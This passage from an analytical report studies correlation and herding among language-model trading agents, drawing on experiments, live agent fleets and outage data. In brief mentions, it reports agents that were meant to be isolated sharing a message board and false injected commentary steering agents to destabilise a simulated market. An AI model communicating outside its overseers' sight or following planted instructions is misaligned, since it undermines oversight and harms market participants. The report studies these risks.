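If thousands of agents run on one model, how closely its copies correlate matters more than how closely it resembles other models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In each trial, the agents bet on 50 questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. An automated market maker raised the price of an answer as agents bought it, and an agent bet only if its confidence in an answer was higher than the current price.

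The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 made no clear difference to accuracy, and the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

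Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different developers, running each agent alone. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, while different models averaged 0.40. These are raw correlations, so differences in question difficulty must account for some of each figure. But all the models faced the same kind of questions, so the gap of 0.28 is reasonable evidence that sharing a model increases correlation. A mixture of Llama and Qwen agents had an effective number of about 2.3, which is an improvement on 1.4 but still low for ten agents.

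The study attributes most of the similarity to preference training, in which a developer trains a model to favour the answers that people or a scoring model prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Begin and colleagues see this as a cause of monoculture, but the comparison doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models converge. Copies of one model can differ only through chance and what they have seen, so anything that makes that model's answers more consistent also makes its copies more alike.

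In some settings, agents should try to make different choices from one another. A trade is less profitable if everyone else makes it, and a delivery route is slower if every driver takes it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied this with the minority game, in which each player picks one of two sides and those on the less popular side win a point while the rest lose one. Eleven agents played 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model. Each agent saw the winning sides of the previous three rounds but not the other agents' current choices.

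Copies of the smaller model made almost uncorrelated choices. The choices of the larger model's copies had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in mixed groups and 0.16 when all eleven agents used that model. In the latter case, the variance of the net vote was 2.59 times that of eleven independent coin tosses, so the effective number of independent agents was 11 / 2.59, or about four.

The larger model's advantage disappeared as more agents used it. A single agent running on it scored 0.11 points a round more than the others. With two or three such agents there was no advantage, and with six they scored 0.33 less than the rest. Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose each agent on the smaller model leans toward one side with probability 1/2 + e, and each agent on the larger model picks the opposite side with probability q. The side that the larger model's agents pick becomes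 the more popular one, so they start to lose, once their share of the population passes

f* = 2e / (2e + 2q - 1)

The estimates were e = 0.039 and q = 0.737, which give a threshold of 0.14, close to the measured 0.13. But the experiment was so small that the prediction could have fallen anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The experiment used one pair of models and one prompt, with only one to three runs per combination. The reversal requires only that the six agents follow the same rule, and the evidence that they were reading the other agents' habits is weak.

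Giving each agent a private random number to use as it liked lowered the correlation between copies of the larger model in two of three mixed groups but didn't restore their advantage. Only 58 percent of their choices matched the obvious way to use the number, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

### When shared behaviour does harm

Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market, because correlated answers to a questionnaire don't harm anyone. They set the true value of the market's single asset at 100, then changed it to 120 after a third of the rounds and to 90 after two thirds. The traders were copies of one model and "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales.

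When the models received an accurate estimate of the true value, replacing random traders with models brought the price closer to the true value. The three models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. When models did all the trading, the Gemini model had the lowest average pricing error, at about 1.3, and Sonnet had the highest, at about 2.1. The Gemini model placed the largest orders for a given mispricing, and Sonnet the smallest. The copies' agreement was useful here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

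In the next experiment, every trader received eight pieces of commentary each round. In one version the commentary was generic and mixed, and in the other all eight pieces falsely claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With the false commentary, the pricing error rose steeply as models replaced random traders, reaching five to seven times the error in a market of random traders alone. With the mixed commentary, every order by a model moved the price toward the true value. With the false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet, the most capable of the three models.

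This is good evidence that a common false input can turn agents that stabilise a market into agents that destabilise it. It is weaker evidence about capability and correlation, because each market contained copies of one model and the experiment never compared highly correlated models with less correlated ones. The false commentary also included trading instructions, so the agents may have destabilised the market partly because they followed bad instructions. A real market has many assets, and traders who could profit by correcting the error. The false-commentary runs used three repetitions per setting, and newer models had surpassed those used in all the market runs by late 2026.

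### Models that don't follow the crowd

An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists seems to suggest the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals, replacing them with four AI models. Eight traders took turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time and could also see the price and everyone's earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the private signal to trade with the majority.

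In the first version of the market, the models never herded and fully followed their signals in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for people. In the second version, the price responded slowly to trades, so following earlier buyers could be profitable. The models still followed their own signals 97 percent of the time.

The models' explanations for their choices show that they avoided the crowd partly by overlooking useful evidence. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row. An agent with a bad signal reasoned that the asset still had a 30 percent chance of being worth 100, so its expected value was 30 and it was cheap. The agent ignored what the four sales implied about other traders' signals.

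Hansen and Lee then tried to make them herd. Telling a model that it was a professional trained to maximise its firm's profits made little difference, and neither did changing the pay. But when the prompt stated at each step whether herding was the most profitable choice, the share of decisions that were herding rose from zero to 47 percent. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a later presentation of the work, gives a breakdown for the second version of the market:

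| Decision | Finance professionals | Models | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one signal and didn't trade on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Traded the same way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Part of the row above that was herding | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Didn't trade whatever the signal | 17% | 0% | 0% |

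The professionals herded in only about 6 percent of decisions, so the models had little room to herd less. The prompted models herded far more than people. A trading firm would probably train its agents for profit, so their behaviour could be closer to the last column than to the middle one, though a real firm wouldn't know in advance when herding would be profitable.

The experiment doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, because it tests only whether agents follow one another. It also gives each trader separate information. If eight traders always follow independent signals that are right 70 percent of the time, the trades of any two have a correlation of 0.16 across many rounds, and the eight have an effective number of 3.8. If all eight follow the same signal, they all make the same trade, and agents that read the same news service are closer to this case.

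Models can also treat other people's opinions as information. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts, and note that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more under stress, when herding would do the most damage.

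### Why live correlation may differ

Ross and colleagues split the part of an agent's action that its baseline doesn't explain into three. Write A for the variance that agents on the same family of models share, E for the variance that all agents share because of their common environment, and O for the variance peculiar to one agent. If the parts are independent, then

correlation within a family = (A + E) / (A + E + O)

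correlation between families = E / (A + E + O)

Suppose a test gives A = 0.3, E = 0.1 and O = 0.6, so the correlations are 0.40 and 0.10. If operators then give their agents very different instructions and O rises to 1.6, the correlations fall to 0.20 and 0.05. If instead a false report reaches every agent and E rises to 1.1, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.55. Live correlation can therefore be higher or lower than the test result, even when the models are the same.

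Instructions can have a large effect on how correlated agents are. In simulations by Lopez-Lira (2025), models consistently traded as value investors, momentum traders or market makers when told to. A value investor buys shares that look cheap and a momentum trader buys shares that are rising, so two copies of one model with different instructions could take opposite sides of a trade. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. An instruction template shared by many operators would raise correlation.

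Tools can also raise or lower correlation. A test usually puts the facts in the prompt, while a live agent looks them up. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* attributes herding among agents to overlap in what they retrieve. The surrounding software can change behaviour even when the task stays the same. Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents with requests based on false claims. Gemini 3.5 Flash complied without comment in three of six cases when it ran in Google's own software, and in all six when it ran in another company's.

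Most tests also start each scenario afresh, but a deployed agent may remember its earlier trades. Different experiences could make two copies trade differently, while a crash they both remember could make both more cautious at the same time. Loss limits and other client settings can also override a model's choices. Correlation also depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between Llama copies from 0.85 to 0.54, with almost no loss of accuracy.

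Providers can change a model without notice, as Parikh warns, so a test result may be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed. In a questionnaire, one model's answer also doesn't move the price shown to the next, so it can't start a chain of sales like the one that worsened the losses of August 2007.

Live correlation can be higher than in any of these tests. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) kept a live record of daily share recommendations from three companies' models and found a correlation of 0.96 between the models' errors.

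### A standing panel of test scenarios

A supervisor could still learn a good deal by running a fixed set of scenarios on every new model. Parikh's study shows that this is cheap. It sent identical prompts to models from many companies, at a median cost of three cents per model for the simpler tests and about $2 per configuration for coding agents. When asked only to pick a word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. When asked for a tree, the models said oak 94 percent of the time.

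These questions are trivial, but no answer is better than another, so the models can't be agreeing because they are right. Most measures of agreement don't rule that out. A trading panel could include similar cases, such as two shares with the same price, risk and prospects. If most models bought the one listed first, the cause would be a shared habit.

Each scenario would need several wordings. Parikh asked models to endorse one of two reasonable options and ended the question with either "right?" or "maybe?". That one word changed how often they agreed by 25 percentage points on average. With only one wording, testers could mistake a shared reaction to a phrase for a shared view of the market.

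Some scenarios must stay the same so that results are comparable from year to year, but providers may then train on them, deliberately or not. A sensible design would keep half the scenarios fixed and replace the other half each round. If correlation rises only on the fixed half, training on those scenarios is a likely reason. The panel should cover quiet markets, crashes and false reports separately, and should run each model both alone and inside the most common agent software. Repeating the fixed half every month would help catch unannounced updates. With 200 scenarios, five repeats and 20 models, one round takes 20,000 calls, fewer than the 31,900 that Chong and colleagues made for their pilot.

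To estimate rho for a whole market, the supervisor also needs each model's share of the agents, w_g. If R_gh is the test correlation between models g and h, and R_gg is the correlation between copies of model g, then for a large population

rho = sum over all g and h of w_g w_h R_gh

The figures from Begin and colleagues, 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models, can illustrate the calculation. If 60 percent of agents use model A, 30 percent use B and 10 percent use C, the squared shares add up to 0.46. Rho is then 0.46 × 0.68 + 0.54 × 0.40, or about 0.53, and the effective number can't exceed 1.9. Spreading the agents evenly over ten models would lower rho only to 0.43 and raise the limit to 2.3, because the models still resemble one another.

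Suppose B's provider releases a new version whose correlation with A is 0.70 instead of 0.40. Once B's users have switched, rho will rise by 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.11, and the limit on the effective number will fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The panel could show this on the day of the release, while operators are still deciding whether to upgrade.

A panel like this changes only when the models, their shares or the scenarios do, so it would miss a false report that reached every agent this morning. But it provides a baseline for the live reading. If the panel predicts a rho of 0.2 for ordinary conditions and the agents' orders show 0.5, the models' own similarity probably doesn't account for the difference, and the supervisor should look for a common feed, template or loss limit.

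## What live agent fleets show and how to find the cause

Evidence from live trading agents is scarce. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied a herding measure to agents' live trading or recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. The fullest account comes from the DX Research Group, a laboratory that built two trading platforms and logged what the agents on them did. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe both groups of agents, which they call fleets, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

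### Three weeks in one market

The first fleet traded from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and an AI agent chose each account's trades. Users could adjust five sliders, such as risk and trade size, and write a strategy in plain words, but could not pick individual trades. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. Several times an hour, each agent received market data, its portfolio and its user's instructions, then chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. It could trade 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends mostly on how much attention they attract, and paid a 2.3 percent fee on each trade.

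On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in one minute. Each agent had at most about 15 turns an hour, so if turns were evenly spread, at most about 860 agents had a turn in that minute, and at least half of them bought FEET. Over the three weeks, the market averaged only about 600 trades an hour across all tokens.

The agents also sold together. Barton and colleagues count 3,878 bursts in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest contained 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. The average Jaccard overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 0.304 to 0.473 during the run.

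The median account finished with 49 percent of its starting value, and only 16 percent of accounts made a profit. Because fees were high and most owners lost money, these figures can't show how much of the losses came from herding.

However, 92.9 percent of trades fell in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, an earlier paper about the same market, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that copies of one model can behave differently when their settings, portfolios and instructions differ. The activity setting affected how often agents traded, from 2.8 percent of their turns at the lowest setting to 16.8 percent at the highest.

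But a window needs only one purchase and one sale to count as two-sided. If 100 agents trade and each has a 95 percent chance of buying, the window will almost certainly contain at least one sale, even though nearly all the orders are purchases. Busy windows, where herding matters most, will nearly always pass the test. The net order in each window, or the corrected herding measure described earlier, would be more informative. Anyone could calculate both, because the trades are on a public blockchain.

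The other two figures need baselines. Suppose that half of the fleet's roughly 300,000 actions were sales, spread evenly over the three weeks and the 12 tokens. Independent agents would then sell the same token ten or more times in about 370 of the ten-minute windows. If the same number of sales were spread over only six tokens, that number would rise to about 5,800. The reported count lies between the two, so it can't be treated as evidence of herding without comparing it with each token's usual volume. The FEET hour is too extreme for usual volume to explain.

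The rise in overlap has a similar weakness. The organisers eliminated the weakest token at intervals, which left the agents with fewer to choose from. Two accounts that each hold five tokens picked at random have an average overlap of about 0.28 when there are 12 tokens and about 0.47 when there are eight. The eliminations could therefore have produced most of the rise even if the agents' preferences had not converged.

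### What a single platform can't show

The accounts had many owners, but the agents shared a model, a prompt template, market data and a trading schedule. They also influenced one another through the market, since each purchase of FEET raised the volume and momentum that later agents saw. Barton and colleagues "do not isolate a single cause", but they suspect that the shared model, template and data amplified a kind of rush that is also common among human speculators.

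The record shows that a stampede happened even though thousands of owners had chosen their own settings and instructions. A regulator could reasonably worry about a broker that offers one agent to all its customers. But the record can't show how often agents from separate firms, with different models and software, would do the same. It also can't show whether the agents herded more than people would have, because no people traded in that market.

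The second fleet does have a human comparison. From June to August 2026, around 100 agents at a time traded perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange (contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire). Most used pretend money at real prices. Over four days in August, about 78 percent of the positions they opened were bets on a rising price, against about 60 percent for a sample of small traders on the same exchange. But on one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same model, so the gap could reflect that model, the platform or the kind of user it attracts.

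### Comparing pairs of agents

In a market with several models, a supervisor can use live correlations to estimate the split that Ross and colleagues use. If pairs of agents that share a model have an average correlation of 0.5 and other pairs average 0.3, about 0.2 comes from the shared model and 0.3 from what all the agents share.

This subtraction assumes that pairs on the same model have nothing else extra in common. In practice they often do, because a vendor may sell one model together with one prompt template. Suppose that the true correlations are these:

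| | Same template | Different templates |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Different models | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Sharing a model adds 0.18 to the correlation whether or not the operators also share a template, and sharing a template adds 0.12. But if every operator on the same model also used the same template, the supervisor would see only the 0.50 and the 0.20, and would attribute the whole 0.30 difference to the model. To separate the two effects, the supervisor needs at least a few operators that use the common model with their own template, or the common template with another model. Operators that choose the same model may also have similar clients, so it makes sense to compare pension funds with pension funds and day traders with day traders.

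The subtraction also wrongly treats different models as unrelated. In the naming tasks in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), mixing models lowered agreement but left it above the human level. Some of the 0.3 may therefore come from habits that all the models share. The 0.2 measures how much less similar agents would be if they were spread across the models now on sale, and understates how much of their similarity comes from using language models at all. Jo and colleagues also found that their results on exam data depended on the comparison group.

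A third assumption is that the contributions add up. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Groups of four copies of one model had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. Ideally, a third of the group would take part. Each prompt also contained a long random identifier that was irrelevant to the task, and the models behaved as if they took part whenever that number fell below a cut-off.

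When each agent had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as independent agents would. When all four agents shared an identifier, 91 percent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's were unanimous, against 19 and 22 percent expected by chance. Their average penalties for missing the target were 3.8 and 3.5 times those expected for independent agents. For four agents that ratio equals 1 + 3 rho, so the correlation rho was about 0.93 and 0.83, compared with roughly zero when the identifiers differed.

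That correlation required both the model and the identifier, so it makes little sense to divide it between them. A trading agent might treat an order number or the label on a news item in the same way. A supervisor can look for such combinations in a table like the one above. If sharing a model adds 0.25 to the correlation among agents with the same feed but only 0.05 among agents with different feeds, the model matters mainly because of what it does with that feed.

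The comparison also needs enough agents on the less popular models. In the second DX fleet, the 91 agents formed 4,095 pairs. Up to 440 of these had different models, but all of them included at least one of the same five agents, so one unusual agent among the five could change the result. More days of data would help less than they seem to, because the same events affect all pairs. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions opened on the same day as separate evidence made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Resampling whole days, with all their trades, avoids this problem.

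### Watching what happens when something changes

Sudden changes can reveal causes that comparing pairs would miss. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests studying how markets react to discrete events, such as the launch of a trading algorithm, because authorities have otherwise found it hard to attribute correlations to AI. It cites research on US share trading during ChatGPT outages.

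That research began with Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025). Trading volume fell by roughly 6 percent during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an interview with Cheng. Some investors were evidently relying on the chatbot. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades lined up with AI-derived sentiment soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped doing so during outages.

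*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used the same idea to test for correlation. The study covered 21 full ChatGPT outages during trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. For 2,340 stocks, it compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Within an industry, the strongest common factor normally explained 20.8 percent of the variance in stock returns, but only 14.1 percent during outages. For the whole market, the figures were 17.0 and 11.4 percent. When many stocks are about equally correlated, this percentage is close to their average correlation, so returns became about a third less correlated during the outages.

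The evidence from orders is weaker. If ChatGPT made small investors trade alike, their orders should have been more one-sided when it was working than during outages, but He found no significant difference. The balance of buying and selling did swing more during outages, which He attributes to the return of independent opinions. But the formula for the effective number of agents shows that more independent traders should produce a steadier total. ChatGPT could have reduced the swings by keeping orders steadily on one side, but then orders would also have been more one-sided while it was working.

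He and Cheng both found that prices moved less during outages, but they also interpreted this differently. Cheng and colleagues took it to mean that fewer well-informed people were trading, and found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. The smaller moves suggested to He that fewer people were overreacting together, and He pointed out that price falls after heavy selling by small investors tended to reverse within days when ChatGPT was available. Neither study had data on which investors used the chatbot or what it told them. Both studies concern people who ask for advice, so they are indirect evidence about agents that trade on their own.

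During an outage, a person without ChatGPT can still trade, but an agent without its model must stop or switch to another. If agents stop, the supervisor learns how the market behaves without them, not how they would behave if they were independent. If they switch, comparing their correlation before and after shows what the original model contributed. Cheng told Lee that large institutions already have rival tools. If most of them chose the same backup, an outage could make firms that normally use different models behave more alike.

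An AI outage would barely affect some automated traders. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compared AI outages with records of trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level, but programs already running continued to exploit price differences at 99 percent of their normal rate, because their owners needed AI only to write the code. If one AI model had written the same flaw into a thousand programs, they could all fail together, and an outage test would miss that risk.

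Wu's registry contains 709 outages that affected developers, across 17 model companies, each lasting between an hour and a day. It offers many more natural experiments than the 21 that He used and allows a better comparison, since agents on unaffected models can serve as a control group. But among outages with a known cause, 20 percent came from a deployment or configuration change. An outage may therefore coincide with a model change, and agents may behave differently once service returns.

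Model updates are more useful events for supervisors, because the agents keep trading throughout. Suppose a provider updates the model behind group A, and the correlation within that group rises from 0.50 to 0.62. In group B, whose model hasn't changed, it rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Something else seems to have made all the agents more alike that week, so the effect of the update is about 0.12 - 0.05 = 0.07. By the error formula given earlier, an effect that small needs about 1,600 one-minute windows on each side of the update, or roughly four trading days, to be two standard errors above zero.

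The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Operators that stay on the old version for a few weeks make the best control group, because they differ little from the others except in timing. A provider could improve the comparison further by moving its customers to the new version in random order.

### Testing the software around the model

An agent sees the market only through the software that its operator or vendor has built. In the second DX fleet, for example, agents could trade about 100 contracts, but their screen listed only nine: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most traded. The fourth-biggest riser was usually much like the third but wasn't listed.

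Between 16 June and 24 July, the agents chose the third-biggest riser 290 times and the fourth 160 times. Barton and colleagues estimate that being just inside the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with a margin of error from 1.49 to 2.06. Because the contracts on either side of the boundary were so similar, the display is the most likely explanation. This is the only result in the record that they call cleanly causal.

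A short calculation suggests that such a list can raise correlation. The nine displayed contracts attracted 46.5 percent of the agents' new positions, compared with the 8.9 percent expected from random choice. Two agents choosing at random from 100 contracts would pick the same one 1 percent of the time. If 46.5 percent of choices are spread evenly over nine contracts and the rest over the other 91, the two agents pick the same one 2.7 percent of the time. Some of this concentration would happen without a list, because traders notice big price moves anyway, so only the jump at the boundary isolates the effect of the display.

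Small edits to a shared prompt can also change how a whole fleet behaves. Before the first market opened, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of agents that mentioned fees in their reasoning rose from 3 to 74 percent, though the model and wording stayed the same. In another test, the prompt emphasised that a token's price was crashing, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders for it in three hours, even though holders were due compensation. When the group put the compensation first, the agents kept much more of their money invested.

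An operator can look for such effects by replaying saved situations to the same model and changing one feature at a time, such as the order of a list. It should also run two identical versions against each other to see how much they differ by chance. When Barton and colleagues did this in the second fleet, identical templates ended up about $3,500 apart in profit. Differences in the agents' choices usually show up sooner than differences in profit, which depends heavily on luck.

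Each situation needs many replays. In one test on the second platform, the group gave models each situation three times and made them choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90 to 95 percent. These changes weren't necessarily mistakes, since several options may have suited the strategy equally well, but they make a single replay weak evidence of what any of these models tended to do.

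### Checking whether agents influence one another

An investigation should also check whether the agents communicated directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had shared a message board. Even if the investigation finds no messages, the agents may still have influenced each other. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that behaviour can spread through a shared environment as well as from agent to agent.

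In a market, that environment includes the price. The DX group saved the full prompt behind each decision, so it could in principle replay the FEET hour with the price and volume frozen at their levels before the rush. If nearly as many agents still bought FEET, the likely cause would be their shared model, template or news. If few did, they were probably reacting to one another's purchases. A supervisor without saved prompts could look at the timing of purchases instead, although agents on slower servers would seem to follow faster ones even if they weren't reacting to them.

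### Why the cause matters

Suppose every agent in a market uses the same model and rho is 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the model and 0.3 from a common news feed. The effective number of agents can't exceed two. If each agent moved to a different, unrelated model, rho would fall to 0.3 and the limit would rise to 3.3. If the agents kept the model but used independent news sources, rho would fall to 0.2 and the limit would rise to five. Requiring operators to use several model providers would be disruptive, and in this example it would lower rho less than diversifying the news sources.

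If the cause is a template or a displayed list, the vendor that built it may be able to fix it in an afternoon without anyone changing models. The remedy for identical loss limits is to vary the prices at which they trigger. If agents are reacting to one another's sales, even a perfectly diverse set of models may not stop the chain of sales, and slowing the trading may help more. If agents that should be isolated are exchanging messages, the operator has a security problem and has to close the channel. And if the agents agree because they have all read the same accurate news, making them disagree would only make them worse at their job.

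## Testing whether the indicator warns of harm

A supervisor could measure rho correctly and find out why it rose, yet still not know whether anyone is about to lose money, because losses also depend on how large the agents' orders are, how fast they arrive and who is willing to take the other side.

### Why correlation and damage can differ

Correlated agents sometimes improve a market, as they did in Ross and colleagues' simulation when the agents had accurate information. Agents may also agree only on which assets to swap. If 1,000 agents each sell $10,000 of bank shares and buy $10,000 of oil shares, their trades in both are perfectly correlated and bank shares may fall sharply, but their net order for the whole market is zero.

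Agents can also seem independent when they share a risk. For example, a thousand agents may disagree about every company but all follow a rule to sell when the market becomes volatile. Measuring their views would not reveal this shared rule before it made them sell together.

Rho also doesn't measure how much money the agents are trading, because standardising the orders removes that information. Ten identical agents with $1,000 each have a higher rho than a thousand loosely correlated funds, but they can't crash a large market.

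### A simulated population of investment agents

Kohli designed the simulation mentioned earlier to find out when investment agents make market falls worse. It contains 20 shares, whose underlying returns come from blocks of real American data. Each agent uses one provider's model and goes through the same steps every day:

1. It forms a view of each share. Part of the view is common to all models, part is specific to its provider and part is specific to the client. The recent price trend also affects it.
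2. If the client talks to it that day, it moves the portfolio toward the shares it favours. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves.
3. It runs an automatic risk check whether or not the client talks to it. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30 percent have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15 percent loss.
4. It trades. The agents' combined orders move prices, which affect the next day's views and risk checks.

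The agents are formulas, not language models, though Kohli based the correlation between providers on Ross and colleagues' measurements. The effect of orders on a share's price is

price change = Y × sigma × sqrt(F)

where sigma is the share's daily volatility, F is the volume of the agents' net orders that the market has not yet absorbed, in days of normal trading, and Y is a constant that is larger in markets where orders move prices more. With Y at 1 and sigma at 1.2 percent, unabsorbed sales of a quarter of a day's volume lower the price by 0.6 percent.

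Kohli measures harm by how far agents push the market down over five days, using the fall that only 1 percent of five-day periods exceed. This tail loss rose from 1.4 percent when agents held 5 percent of the market to 2.2 percent when they held 15 percent. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have missed the increase in tail loss.

The damage also depended on the kind of crash. When Kohli replayed real price histories with agents holding 10 percent of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and started buying again before the low, which made the low 1.5 percentage points shallower.

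#### Why similar views did not raise market-wide losses

In the baseline, one provider served about 80 percent of agents. The average correlation between views was about 0.49, so the effective number of independent views couldn't exceed about two. But market-wide tail losses were no higher than with many equal providers. When agents acted strongly on their views, the tail loss was 1.4 percent with a single provider and 2.1 percent with fully independent views.

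Part of the reason is that views mostly lead agents to swap one share for another. Because the price formula takes the square root of net orders, these swaps could even reduce the market's fall. Suppose agents have bought 10 units of one share and sold 10 of another, and then a risk rule makes them sell 6 units of each. Their net orders become +4 and -16, so the price effects are +2 and -4, which average -1. Without the earlier swap, the average effect would be -2.4.

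If price effects were proportional to orders, the swap would not change the average. Kohli reran the simulation with proportional effects, and the link between concentrated views and smaller losses weakened, but the two estimates were too imprecise to confirm the explanation.

Concentration mattered much more when one provider's model received false information. A five-day pessimistic error caused a fall of about 1.05 percent when it affected a provider with 80 percent of agents, and 0.19 percent when it affected one with 10 percent. A supervisor worried about faulty updates therefore has reason to watch each provider's share of agents, even if that share is a poor guide to ordinary market-wide selling.

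### Kohli's forecasting test

The simulation also gave Kohli a way to compare possible warning indicators. The main one is a fragility index:

index = 10,000 × Y × sigma × sqrt(sd(q)) / (1 - k)

Here sigma is the market's daily volatility, and sd(q) is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily net order, expressed as a fraction of normal daily volume. The loop gain k, described earlier, measures how strongly falling prices lead to further selling.

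If Y is 1, sigma is 0.012, sd(q) is 0.16 and k is 0.04, the index is 10,000 × 0.012 × 0.4 / 0.96 = 50. Doubling volatility alone raises it to 100, while doubling the swings in agents' orders alone raises it only to 71.

Kohli generated 240 economies that differed in their number of providers, risk rules, market conditions and other features, and ran each for five years. Kohli then used indicators calculated from the first half of each run to forecast the tail loss in the second half. The forecasting equations were fitted on 160 economies and tested on the other 80. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than predicting the average.

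| Indicator | Share of variation explained | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Swings in agents' combined orders | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of views | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of trades | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Concentration of providers | -0.01 | 0.59 |

The index was clearly the best at forecasting losses, though its average error was still large compared with the median loss of 0.87 percent. Leaving out the loop gain did not change its score. Correlation of views had some forecasting value, but unexpectedly, economies with more similar views tended to have smaller losses.

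Kohli's approximation helps explain the poor result for correlation of trades. In it, the swings in combined orders are proportional to the agents' market share times the square root of rho. The index takes the square root of those swings, so doubling it requires a 16-fold rise in rho but only a fourfold rise in market share. The agents' share also varied 30-fold across the economies, so its effect could easily outweigh differences in correlation.

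Each economy in the test kept the same settings throughout, so the index was distinguishing fragile markets from sturdy ones. A live indicator has the harder task of identifying the dangerous days in a single market. There, the agents' share changes slowly, and a jump in correlation could account for much more of the daily change in risk.

The index also had an unfair advantage because Kohli derived its form from the same model that generated the losses, including the square-root rule for prices. A real market may follow another rule, and a supervisor would have to estimate Y. The results were also sensitive to how liquidity behaves under stress. When Kohli let liquidity shrink further than usual, one of three simulated economies collapsed completely.

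The test used no orders from real agents because, as Kohli notes, such data do not yet exist at scale. The test is good evidence that an indicator should include order size and the state of the market, but it can't establish how well the index would work outside the simulation.

### How many agents turn correlation into a crash

A second simulation uses decisions by real language models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a holding of 300 shares and asked them to buy, sell or hold in 108 situations. When a situation included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 percent of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

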